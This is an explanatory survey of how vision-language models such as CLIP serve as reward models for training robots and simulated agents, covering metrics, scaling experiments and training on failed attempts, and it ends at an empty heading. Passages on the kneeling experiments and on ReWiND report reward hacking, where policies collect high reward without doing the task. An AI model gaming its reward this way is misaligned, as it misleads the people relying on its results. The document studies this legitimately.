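# How well vision-language models infer rewards and goals from images

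## What it means to infer a reward from images, and how accuracy is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together and returns either a similarity score or text. Researchers who train robots and simulated agents use VLMs to assess, from pictures or video, how far the behaviour of a machine or a person met a goal, or to infer what the goal was. A robot can be trained on the VLM's output, and errors in that output then lead to errors in the robot's behaviour. Errors are likely when success and failure look almost alike, or when the goal is something no single picture shows, such as a rule or an order of events.

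The signal belongs to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent (a robot arm, say, or a character in a game) observes its surroundings and acts, over and over. The rule or neural network that picks the action is the agent's policy. After each step, or at the end of an attempt, the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes the policy so that the rewards add up to more. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the quantity to maximise as the average, over the attempts a policy produces, of

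r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In a simulator, a programmer can often write code that computes rewards from positions and speeds. This is harder for tasks such as scrambling an egg or cleaning a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is unclear what function of a robot's sensors would reward such tasks, and that a simple stand-in often yields behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. A reward model replaces the hand-written code and produces the reward from observations. A VLM is an attractive candidate because its training data already include many examples of everyday objects such as eggs and tables. The same judgments also have uses outside training. *FailBench*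 (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists filtering training data, ranking policies and deciding whether a robot should retry, and notes that systems typically treat these judgments as ground truth.

### Two kinds of model

Contrastive models compare an image with a sentence. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each training batch contains N matching pairs, and training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and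 lowers that of the N² − N false ones. A batch of four pairs, for example, gives 16 pairings, 12 of them false; the real batches held 32,768 pairs. Radford and colleagues first tried predicting the exact words of each caption, but dropped that approach because it scaled poorly.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP as a reward model with no further training. They wrote one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", rendered each state of the simulated robot as an image, and used the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the sentence and the image as the reward. *Subgoals as Compass* (2026) still uses this method, building rewards from CLIP and an ordered list of sub-goals for MiniGrid, a set of small simulated grid mazes. CLIP takes one still image at a time, so Wybitul, Gunter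 and colleagues (2024), in *ViSTa Dataset*, applied it to video by averaging the vectors of 32 frames. The average does not depend on the order of the frames.

Generative models answer in text. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into vectors and a large language model uses those vectors and the question to write a reply. The reply may be a yes or no, a number, or a chain of reasoning that ends in either.

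A reward can also be computed from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, instead of from its written reply. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a video and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, then asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True". A probability of 0.05 gives −3.0 and a probability of 0.8 gives −0.22, so the reward rises towards zero as evidence of completion increases.

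### Stated and unstated goals

Suppose a robot is told to put the red cup on the shelf. A judge of this robot already has the goal and only needs to decide how well the images match it. The goal could also be given as a photograph of the finished shelf or a recording of somebody else doing the task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, counts all of these as ways to specify a task.

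Suppose a model is given no instruction and sees a recording of a person picking up a red cup and setting it on a shelf. The person may have wanted the cup there, or may have been clearing the table, putting away everything red, or moving the cup out of a child's reach. All four goals fit the recording, so examining it more closely won't show which is right. A second recording in which the person leaves a red plate where it is would rule out the goal of putting away everything red. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older name for this problem of recovering a reward function from demonstrations.

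Some methods fall between the two tasks. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the people who gave feedback had a one- or two-sentence description of the goal, but the reward model received only their choices between pairs of clips one to two seconds long. About an hour of such choices was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

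What "accurate" can mean depends on whether the goal is stated or inferred. For a stated goal, a tester can compare each score with a label that records what happened. An inferred goal needs a different check, such as whether it matches the person's actual goal or predicts what the person does in a new scene.

### Four forms of output

Even with the goal fixed, "how well did it go?" covers several questions. Suppose the robot is holding the red cup a few inches in front of the shelf, and that putting the cup on the shelf earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting.

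| Form of output | Question | Answer for the held cup |
|---|---|---|
| Success verdict | Is the task done? | No |
| Progress score | How much of the task is done? | About 0.7 |
| Pairwise preference | Which of two recordings is closer to the goal? | This one, over a recording in which the gripper holds the blue cup |
| Expected return | How much reward will this policy still collect on average? | 0.4, if the policy goes on to shelve the cup in 4 of 10 cases |

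The verdict is the easiest output to check, and Navasardyan and colleagues argue that every richer output depends on it. But it can be a poor reward for training. In three simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues trained a VLM to predict either a verdict, a continuous progress score or a progress grade from 1 to 5, and then trained policies on each. Both kinds of progress reward worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the learned verdict did clearly worse. They chose the five grades because people label them more consistently than a continuous scale. They measure error in the grades by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted grade and the true one, so predicting a 4 when the true grade is 5 counts as an error of 1.

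Progress is hard to score when an attempt fails. For an expert demonstration, the usual label is elapsed time, so frame t of T gets t/T and the halfway frame gets 0.5. But there is no obvious score for an attempt in which the robot lifts the cup, drops it, and nudges it towards the shelf. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) calls progress ill-defined for such attempts and costly to annotate. It has one model output progress, success and a preference between two recordings, because it is easy to label a demonstration as better than a failed attempt even when nobody can score the failure. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead combines a score for each single state with a comparison of consecutive states.

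Unlike the other forms, expected return depends on which policy acts next. If the cup slips and lands upright on the table, the verdict is still "no" and progress should fall, but the expected return may hardly change if the policy is good at picking cups up again. It would be lower for a clumsier policy, so even a sharp image can't determine expected return on its own. A number between 0 and 1 from a reward model could be any of these quantities, so the survey by Liang and colleagues, which also introduces the test set RRM-Bench-1K, sorts methods by what their output represents.

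A preference only ranks two things, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number for each. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Strengths of 3 and 1 give 3/4. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, gives

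P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 1.1 gives 0.75, as in the 3-to-1 case. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other. For a video clip, r is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps.

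Training fits the scores by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice the judge made. If the model gives A a probability of 0.75 and the judge chose A, the loss is 0.29. If the judge chose B, the loss is 1.39, and the next update narrows or reverses the gap between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly for ties and discarded pairs that a person could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when the better clip is obvious.

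Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. A high score means that a recording is better than most of those in the training pairs. If none of those recordings showed the cup on the shelf, the best failed attempt among them still gets the top score.

### Fine detail and abstract goals

Fine visual detail means a small visible difference that decides whether the task succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a peg that stops just short of its hole and a gripper that appears closed but never touches the object. The evidence may occupy a few dozen pixels in a shot that shows the whole workspace. With the red cup, the deciding detail could be whether the base rests on the shelf or on its lip, or whether the fingers have let go of the handle. Fine visual detail also includes small differences in an object's state. The videos of Wybitul and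 colleagues include drawers that are open or closed and a banana that goes into a microwave that stays off.

"Abstract" covers more ground, and the literature uses the word for several different difficulties.

One is symbolic rendering, in which the picture is a diagram of the scene and looks little like it. In MountainCar, a standard exercise, a small car must get to the top of a hill, and the default graphics are very plain. CLIP's rewards for the default picture had roughly the right peak but a poor shape around it, and Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a policy on them. They then added realistic textures to the car and the mountain, keeping the goal the same, and with a suitable adjustment to the score the policies succeeded every time. Their explanation is that the original picture was too abstract for a model trained largely on other kinds of image. This is a conjecture, but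 the comparison fits it well.

A goal can also depend on past events. If the instruction is "Rinse the red cup, then put it on the shelf", the final image looks the same whether or not anybody rinsed the cup. Wybitul and colleagues built sets of videos that contain the same actions in different orders. In one video, a person puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks the fork up. In another, the person picks up the fork, puts it back and then turns on the water. Recognising the fork and the sink doesn't help a model tell the two videos apart.

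Other goals are general qualities, such as a table being clean or a movement being careful. People can recognise a clean table, but no list of object positions defines one. Chen and colleagues mean this kind of goal when they describe goals in open-ended environments as "abstract and difficult to quantify". Pairwise preferences suit such goals because a person can pick the cleaner of two tables without a scale of cleanliness.

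Last, the rule itself may be unstated. For example, a model might see six photographs of shelves, three marked right and three marked wrong, where the hidden rule is that red cups stand above blue ones. A puzzle game without instructions provides even less information, because the player must work out what counts as winning from the effects of each move. These senses can overlap. Such a game may also use symbolic graphics and depend on the order of moves, so a low score on it does not show which difficulty caused the failure.

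### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose a test set holds 90 successes and 10 failures. A judge that always outputs "success" is 90% accurate but detects no failures. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, here (1.0 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as random guessing. A judge that gets 72 of the 90 successes and 8 of the 10 failures right has a lower plain accuracy, 80%, but a higher balanced accuracy, 0.8. *TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing medical AI, defines balanced accuracy in clinical terms as the mean of sensitivity and specificity. In FailBench, RoboFAC-7B answered "failure" to nearly everything. It scored 1.00 on a source that contained only failures, but its balanced accuracy across the other sources was 0.51.

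Balanced accuracy does not show which way a judge errs. A lenient judge with accuracy of 0.95 on successes and 0.55 on failures averages 0.75, and so does a strict judge with 0.55 on successes and 0.95 on failures. Used as a reward, the lenient judge rewards 45% of failures, while the strict judge gives no reward for 45% of successes.

Both accuracies require yes-or-no answers. If the model returns a score, someone must choose a threshold, and a bad choice can make a good model look useless. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) interprets it as the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2. The success has the higher score in five of the six success–failure pairs (the exception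 is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the same scores classify two of the three successes and one of the two failures correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.58.

AUROC can be misleading when one outcome is rare, as success usually is early in a robot's training. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a judge that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures will reward 9 successes and 99 failures, so about 8% of the attempts it rewards are successes. Its AUROC and its balanced accuracy of 0.9 would be the same if half the attempts had succeeded.

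Value-order correlation (VOC) evaluates progress scores by their rank correlation with the order of the frames in time. It runs from −1, when the predicted order is exactly reversed, to 1, when it is exactly right. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced VOC along with a method called Generative Value Learning. If five frames in order get scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, their ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The second and third frames are swapped, so the VOC is 0.9. Some later work, including the survey by Liang and colleagues, uses ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead, which gives 0.92 for these scores, so VOC figures from different papers are not always comparable.

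VOC needs no human labels, only recordings of successful attempts, which explains much of its popularity. But a model that only reported the elapsed time would score a perfect 1. So would a model that gave steadily rising scores to a video of the robot shelving the blue cup when the instruction was to shelve the red one. Chen and colleagues warn against treating VOC as a test of whether a score depends on the instruction. They test that separately by scoring each finished recording against its own instruction and against plausible wrong ones.

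## The view that larger general models will suffice

One way to get more accurate rewards is to wait for better general-purpose models. People who hold this view attribute most of the mistakes that present models make to weak vision and weak language understanding, which the developers of general models are working to improve anyway. Rocamonde and colleagues, who used CLIP, expected its limitations to "mostly be overcome as larger and more capable VLMs become available". Specialised reward models also take more work to train. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, point out that these models need robot recordings with labelled failures, which are hard to obtain, and that researchers must repeat the training for every new base model. They can do this only with open models, which tend to be smaller and less capable. A method that relies on prompts alone can use a new model as soon as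 it comes out.

The early evidence dates from late 2023, when two groups trained agents on rewards from CLIP-style models and varied the size of the model.

### The CLIP reward and its baseline

Let **g** be CLIP's vector for the goal sentence and **s** its vector for the image of the current state, each divided by its own length so that both have length 1. For such vectors, the cosine reward of Rocamonde and colleagues is simply the dot product:

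R(s) = **g** · **s**

The program computes **g** once and **s** for every new image. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance ‖**s** − **g**‖² equals 2 − 2(**g** · **s**), which gives a second way to write the same reward:

R(s) = 1 − ½‖**s** − **g**‖²

A state therefore earns more the closer its vector lies to the goal's. But **s** also reflects features of the image that have nothing to do with the goal, such as the colour of the floor, and these move the reward up and down as well. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed an optional correction, goal-baseline regularization. It needs one more sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let **b** be its vector, L the straight line through **b** and **g**, and proj(**s**) the point on L nearest to **s**. The corrected reward is

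R(s) = 1 − ½‖α proj(**s**) + (1 − α)**s** − **g**‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0 this is the plain cosine again.

The geometry is easier to see if we split the gap between **s** and **g** into a part along L, of length d₁, and a part at right angles to L, of length d₂. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is d₁² + d₂². The correction leaves d₁ alone and shrinks d₂ by the factor 1 − α:

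R(s) = 1 − ½(d₁² + (1 − α)²d₂²)

Adding the word "kneeling" moves the text vector along L from **b** to **g**, so d₁ measures how far the image falls short of the goal in that one respect. Everything else about the image is captured by d₂, which has no effect at α = 1. Suppose image A has d₁² = 0.1 and d₂² = 1.3, while image B has d₁² = 0.2 and d₂² = 1.1. The plain cosine is higher for B, at 0.35 against 0.30, although A is closer to the goal along L. At α = 0.5 the order reverses, with 0.79 for A and 0.76 for B.

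The difference between two short sentences may miss something that matters for the task, and a full projection would then throw away useful evidence. For this reason, Rocamonde and colleagues treated α as a setting to tune, and they found most intermediate values better than either 0 or 1.

### Comparing two reward functions

Training a policy on every candidate reward takes a lot of compute, so Rocamonde and colleagues also compared rewards directly. They used the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

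Two reward functions can look different and still favour the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which policy is best. Potential shaping doesn't either. It adds γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward for moving from state x to state x′, where Φ is any function that assigns a bounded number to each state. Over a long attempt the additions cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting state, so they don't favour one policy over another.

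EPIC removes both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward function to a standard form, using average rewards over sampled states and actions to cancel any shaping. It then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, which makes scale irrelevant, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions on a small grid that have the same best route when every move works as intended, but different best routes when the agent can slip. Training a policy in the grid without slipping would not reveal the difference, but the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

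For the humanoid, the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, and the first step then only subtracts a constant. The correlation becomes

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (m₁ − m₀)/σ

where p is the share of goal states in the sample, m₁ and m₀ are CLIP's average rewards for goal and non-goal states, and σ is the standard deviation of all its rewards. If half the states are goal states, the averages are 0.28 and 0.24, and σ is 0.04, then ρ is 0.5 and so is D. In this setting a low EPIC distance means that CLIP separates kneeling from not kneeling.

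The result depends on which states are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function with a false goal that gives more reward than the real one. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on states that a random policy visited, because that policy rarely reached the false goal. The distance was 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Rocamonde and colleagues drew their humanoid images from a training run that used the largest CLIP model, so the sample may lack states that only a smaller model would score too highly.

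Researchers also disagree about what a low EPIC distance guarantees. Gleave and colleagues proved that, if the sample covers the relevant transitions, the distance limits how much reward is lost by a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward function. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that real training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy and that a useful bound should cover all pairs of policies. EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case loss as they define it.

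### Eight poses for a simulated humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues ran their main experiment on a humanoid in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They described each of eight poses in one sentence, kept the first wording they tried, and trained policies for 10 million steps on the plain cosine reward. For each pose, they took the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. One author then watched 100 attempts of 100 steps each and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the steps.

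Kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits all reached 100%. Hands on hips reached 64%, and arms crossed and standing on one leg both scored 0%.

Rocamonde and colleagues give two explanations for the failures. A humanoid with its hands on its hips or its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing, and they conjecture that CLIP could not tell these postures apart. Standing on one leg may instead be very hard or even impossible in the simulator, because the humanoid's feet are round. A larger model might recognise crossed arms, but no reward model can make a body balance if the physics doesn't allow it. In *VLM-RM*, their blog post on the same work, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) leave out the point about the feet and attribute all three failures to CLIP's limited capabilities.

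On the three failed poses, goal-baseline regularization at α = 0.2 gave about the same results as no regularization, and higher values gave worse ones. Removing irrelevant features can't help much if CLIP's vectors barely encode the relevant one. The results in *Reward-Zero* (2026) are consistent with this. Its reward also combines CLIP with a penalty for resembling a baseline, and it rose most steadily on tasks whose goal state looks clearly different from the starting state.

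### Kneeling with four sizes of CLIP

To test the effect of model size, Rocamonde and colleagues used four CLIP models to train the humanoid to kneel, with two training runs for each. The success rate was 0% with the three smaller models, RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, and 100% with ViT-bigG-14, the largest model that was publicly available.

The EPIC distance to human labels improved much more gradually, roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. Each larger model separated kneeling from other states a little better, but only the largest improved the trained humanoid's behaviour. Rocamonde and colleagues note that the point at which training starts to work is hard to predict. This both supports and weakens the argument from scale, because a reward model that looks useless may be one size short of working, but steady improvement on labelled images may bring no better behaviour for a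 long time.

An author again did the rating, and Rocamonde and colleagues warn on their project page that numbers based on human labels "might be misleading", so they posted videos. But a lenient rater could hardly turn 0% into 100%. A bigger weakness is that the test covers only one pose and two runs per model, and the models differ in more than size. RN50 is one of OpenAI's original CLIP models and has a different architecture, while the other three come from the OpenCLIP project, which trained them on a newer and larger collection of images. The cleanest comparison is between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, because they share an architecture family and a data source.

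In preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models, Lindner and colleagues also saw behaviour that looked like reward hacking, in which a policy collects high rewards without doing the task. This behaviour disappeared with larger models. If that holds more widely, larger models give better rewards in the unusual states that a policy seeks out during training, where the quality of the reward matters most.

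The later paper *MVR* (2026) uses this method as a baseline but runs it with ViT-H-14, to match the size of *MVR*'s own video model. A model of that size failed the kneeling test, so the method may do better with a larger model than its scores in *MVR* suggest.

### Drawn-looking scenes

Realistic textures, which turned failure into success in MountainCar, also helped with the kneeling humanoid. With the humanoid's original colours and camera, the success rate was 36%. More realistic colours for the body and background raised it to 91%. Moving the camera to a fixed position, angled slightly down at the humanoid, brought it to 100%.

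The improvement came from changing the picture while the model stayed the same. Supporters of scale can reply that a model trained on a broader range of images would need less of this help. Plain graphics are not always an obstacle. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, CLIP's reward peaked when the pole was upright, even though the scene is a simple drawing.

Later evidence on textures is mixed. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) compared default simulator graphics with a version made to resemble real scenes and found that the change had only a limited effect. It tested vision-language-action models, which control a robot directly, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

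A single image can also hide what decides success. In *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) tested the simulated humanoid on 256 tasks described in text and scored its poses with five VLMs. Some poses looked right from one side and were plainly wrong from another, so they rendered each pose from several viewpoints and averaged the similarity scores. They also describe rewards from VLMs as highly oscillatory, meaning that a small movement can change the score sharply, which makes training slow and unreliable. To avoid this, they used the VLM only to find a high-scoring pose, then used a separately trained policy to move the body into it. A larger model might give smoother scores, but it still couldn't see an arm hidden behind the torso.

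### Rival goals in a house and on a phone

At Google DeepMind, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also used CLIP models without further training, but they turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. Their method compares the image with the goal sentence and with a set of rival goals from the same environment. If cₖ is the cosine similarity between the image and goal k, the probability assigned to the desired goal is a softmax:

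p = exp(c_goal/τ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ/τ)

The sum is over the desired goal and its alternatives, and the temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect p. The agent receives a reward of 1 if p is above a threshold β, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the goal is to open Gmail, the rivals are Google Docs and the clock, and a screenshot has similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24 to the three sentences. With τ = 0.01, p is 0.95, which passes a threshold of 0.9 even though the similarities differ by only a few hundredths. But the softmax depends only on these differences, so a screenshot that matches nothing well, with similarities of 0.20, 0.17 and 0.14, also gets 0.95 and earns the reward. The choice of rivals therefore matters a good deal. Baumli and colleagues drew them at random from goals that they knew the agent could achieve, and kept them fixed during training.

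An attempt ended as soon as the model gave a reward, so a false positive rewarded the wrong behaviour and left the agent no chance to correct it. The agents never received the true reward, which the researchers used only for evaluation.

One set of tasks took place in Playhouse, a simulated home seen from the agent's viewpoint. The agent had to find an object, lift one, or pick one up and place it near another. In the other set, the agent had to open a named app on an emulated Android phone, first from a list of ten common apps and then from a list with fifty more. As training raised the CLIP reward, the true reward also rose on goals held out from training. A gap between the two remained because the model sometimes rewarded failures. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking, but they limit this finding to the length of training they could run.

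They then used recorded Playhouse attempts to compare models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Larger models had higher precision (the share of rewarded states in which the agent had reached the goal) at the same recall (the share of goal states that earned a reward). Agents trained on the larger models' rewards also did better on the true measure. This supports the kneeling result in a different environment, though without the all-or-nothing jump. Here too, the models differed in the design of their image encoders as well as in size.

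The wording of the goal also had a large effect. On the phone tasks, Baumli and colleagues trained agents with four templates, from "Open [TASK]" to "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", and the more descriptive ones worked better. They suggest this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what is in a picture, and a command such as "open" is a poor caption. Some errors that might be blamed on a model's small size can therefore come from how the goal is worded.

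### What the trend can and cannot support

Neither group tested its broadest forecast. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the effect of model size only for kneeling, because human evaluation is expensive. They expect similar results for other tasks. Baumli and colleagues suggest that better VLMs may make it possible to train generalist agents in rich environments without specialised reward training. Both groups used goals that a single image can show, so their experiments provide no direct evidence about goals that depend on past events.

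Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023), in *FoMo rewards*, argue that CLIP has a flaw that size alone may not fix. Drawing on earlier research, they describe it as a "bag-of-words" model that can recognise a person and a hat without registering that the person is wearing the hat. For the same reason, its vectors for "do A then B" and "do B then A" are extremely close. They attribute this to the training objective, so a bigger model with the same objective could well have the same flaw. The objection is weaker for generative models, which learn differently.

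Switching to a language model did not fully solve the problem in their own tests. They fed video features to a language model and used the probability it gave to the instruction as the reward. When they trained the connection between the two models in the simplest way, the average log-probability on a task of putting matching objects into a container was −0.80 for correct recordings and −1.18 for the same recordings played backwards. Adding reversed and frozen recordings to the training as negative examples changed these figures to −1.52 and −77.28. On a rotation task, the reversed recordings still scored as well as the correct ones.

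Rocamonde and colleagues concede that even a highly capable model will produce the wrong reward if the sentence describing the task leaves out something the person wanted, and that this becomes more likely as tasks grow more complex. They recommend monitoring the trained agent independently and, for complex tasks, using a model that can discuss the task with the user.

The forecast looks better in 2026 than these objections might suggest. General models made large gains that year on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. Memmel and colleagues tested their prompting method on 28 models from four families and found that it worked better with more capable models. With GPT-6 Astra, the method came first on three reward benchmarks. One of these was the test set of Lee and colleagues, where a specialised model with 8 billion parameters had beaten much larger general models only ten months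 earlier. Yet when Memmel and colleagues asked VLMs for progress scores without the method's extra steps, the models often scored failed attempts as making progress.

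## The view that models must be trained on failures

A model that scores failed attempts as progress may have seen too few failures, and a larger model trained on similar data could make the same mistake. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that current reward models for robots have this problem. Chatbot developers can easily generate bad text, and people can judge it at once, but a robot has to fail physically, which takes time and can break things. Most robot policies also learn by imitating experts, so the people who assemble robot datasets tend to filter failures out. In the remaining data, a robot that moves towards the goal nearly always reaches it. A reward model can therefore do well in training by tracking movement alone, without learning the boundary between success and failure.

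### What three reward models over-rewarded

Tian and colleagues tested three models. ReWiND is a small network that learns from expert demonstrations and artificial failures. Generative Value Learning prompts a general model, here OpenAI's GPT-5, to score a video's frames in shuffled order. Robo-Dopamine is a VLM further trained on progress labels, and it also receives a picture of the finished task.

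The recordings came from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. For each pair of attempts at the same task that had different human scores, they added up the model's rewards over each recording and checked whether the attempt people scored higher also had the higher total. The result is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

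On picking up and placing objects, the three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. On pouring and on turning objects to a new position, agreement fell to the low or mid 60s, and on tool use it was 52% to 62%. The figures for the hardest tasks are rough, because only 30 tasks involved pouring and 47 involved tools. Because a total grows with the number of frames, a long failed attempt can score higher than a short success unless the recordings are equally long.

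In one recording, for example, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl with the lid, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, but the rewards from ReWiND and Generative Value Learning kept rising.

Tian and colleagues then added failures to the prompt of Generative Value Learning, which needs no retraining. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding images of real failures to the descriptions improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pushing and placing. For pouring and tool use, the prompt also had to include an example of how the reward should fall during a failure. With that example, accuracy improved by about 10%. To get the example rewards, they asked the model ten times to score two attempts, kept an answer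 whose total rewards matched the human preference between the attempts, and used the rewards it gave the worse attempt.

These gains are modest, and the failures came from the same tasks that the model then judged. Tian and colleagues also compared only different kinds of failure material. They did not test adding successes instead, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the failures and how much from just seeing the task.

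Supporters of larger models can object that VLMs have already been trained on many accidents from the internet. Tian and colleagues reply that such footage rarely shows robots and doesn't come with human judgments of what a robot should be penalised for. Another objection is that cameras don't record force or touch, but people judge these attempts well without feeling them. Having reward models estimate their own uncertainty doesn't remove the need for failures either, since measuring how often a model wrongly accepts a failure requires failures to test it on.

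### Making failures out of successes

The easiest way to get examples of failure is to alter successful demonstrations. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues did this in two ways, using a sample from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories.

One way to make failure examples is to keep the video and change the instruction. A VLM describes the video, a language model proposes instructions that the video would fulfil only partly or not at all, and finally a VLM rejects labels that don't fit. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on the shelf. The video would then earn partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. It would earn none if the instruction were to clean the pot. The other way is to cut the video off at an early, middle or late point and leave the instruction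 unchanged.

Each example gets a grade for its final state. Grade 1 means no change relevant to the goal, 2 a small but insufficient change, 3 good progress with major requirements unmet, 4 a single minor requirement unmet, and 5 complete success. Lee and colleagues added RoboArena attempts, with the human scores converted to grades, for a total of 45,072 training examples. They fine-tuned two Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the grade from the instruction and the whole video. They kept the image encoder fixed, so training could change how the model uses visual features but not which features it extracts.

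The test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 recordings with human-checked labels. The larger model had a mean absolute error of 0.665 grades, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.892 for the same Qwen model without the extra training.

Lee and colleagues also retrained the smaller model without parts of the data. Its error was 0.845 with all the data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without either kind of artificial failure. The original Qwen model of that size had an error of 1.032, so fine-tuning mostly on successes made it worse.

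The large improvement is on artificial failures of the same two kinds used in training, so it supports training on failures less strongly than it first appears. On the RoboArena part of the test set, where the failures are real, the error was 0.806 with artificial failures in training and 0.797 without them. The model had real RoboArena failures to learn from in both cases, so there may have been little left to gain.

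The finished model, RoboReward 8B, worked as a reward for real robots. With it, a policy's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With human rewards, the rates reached 75% and 90%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, they reached only 10% and 45%.

A shortened video shows a competent robot stopping too soon, but never one undoing its progress. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates examples of falling progress by playing part of a demonstration backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup and grasps it, reversing the video from the moment of the grasp makes the robot seem to drop the cup. For a demonstration with T frames, the method picks a frame i and a number k, then joins frames 1 to i to the k frames before i in reverse order. The target progress rises to i/T and falls back to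 (i − k)/T. With T = 10, i = 6 and k = 3, the last four targets are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and target progress, and a further term pushes the prediction to zero when the video doesn't match the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues tested the network on failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data. The rank correlation between its rewards and the true order of the attempts was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without. A test on successes alone can mislead, as another experiment showed. When the network also received the position of every frame in the video, its rewards followed the order of frames in successful demonstrations more closely (0.85 instead of 0.79), but the correlation for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network had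 learned to output rising rewards whatever the video showed.

Rewinding successful demonstrations can't reproduce some failures. A grasp played in reverse looks like a controlled release, and no reversed demonstration will show nuts scattering across a table. Tian and colleagues object more generally that altered successes can't represent failures in which a policy keeps reacting to the results of its own mistakes.

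### Learning from failures that nobody has graded

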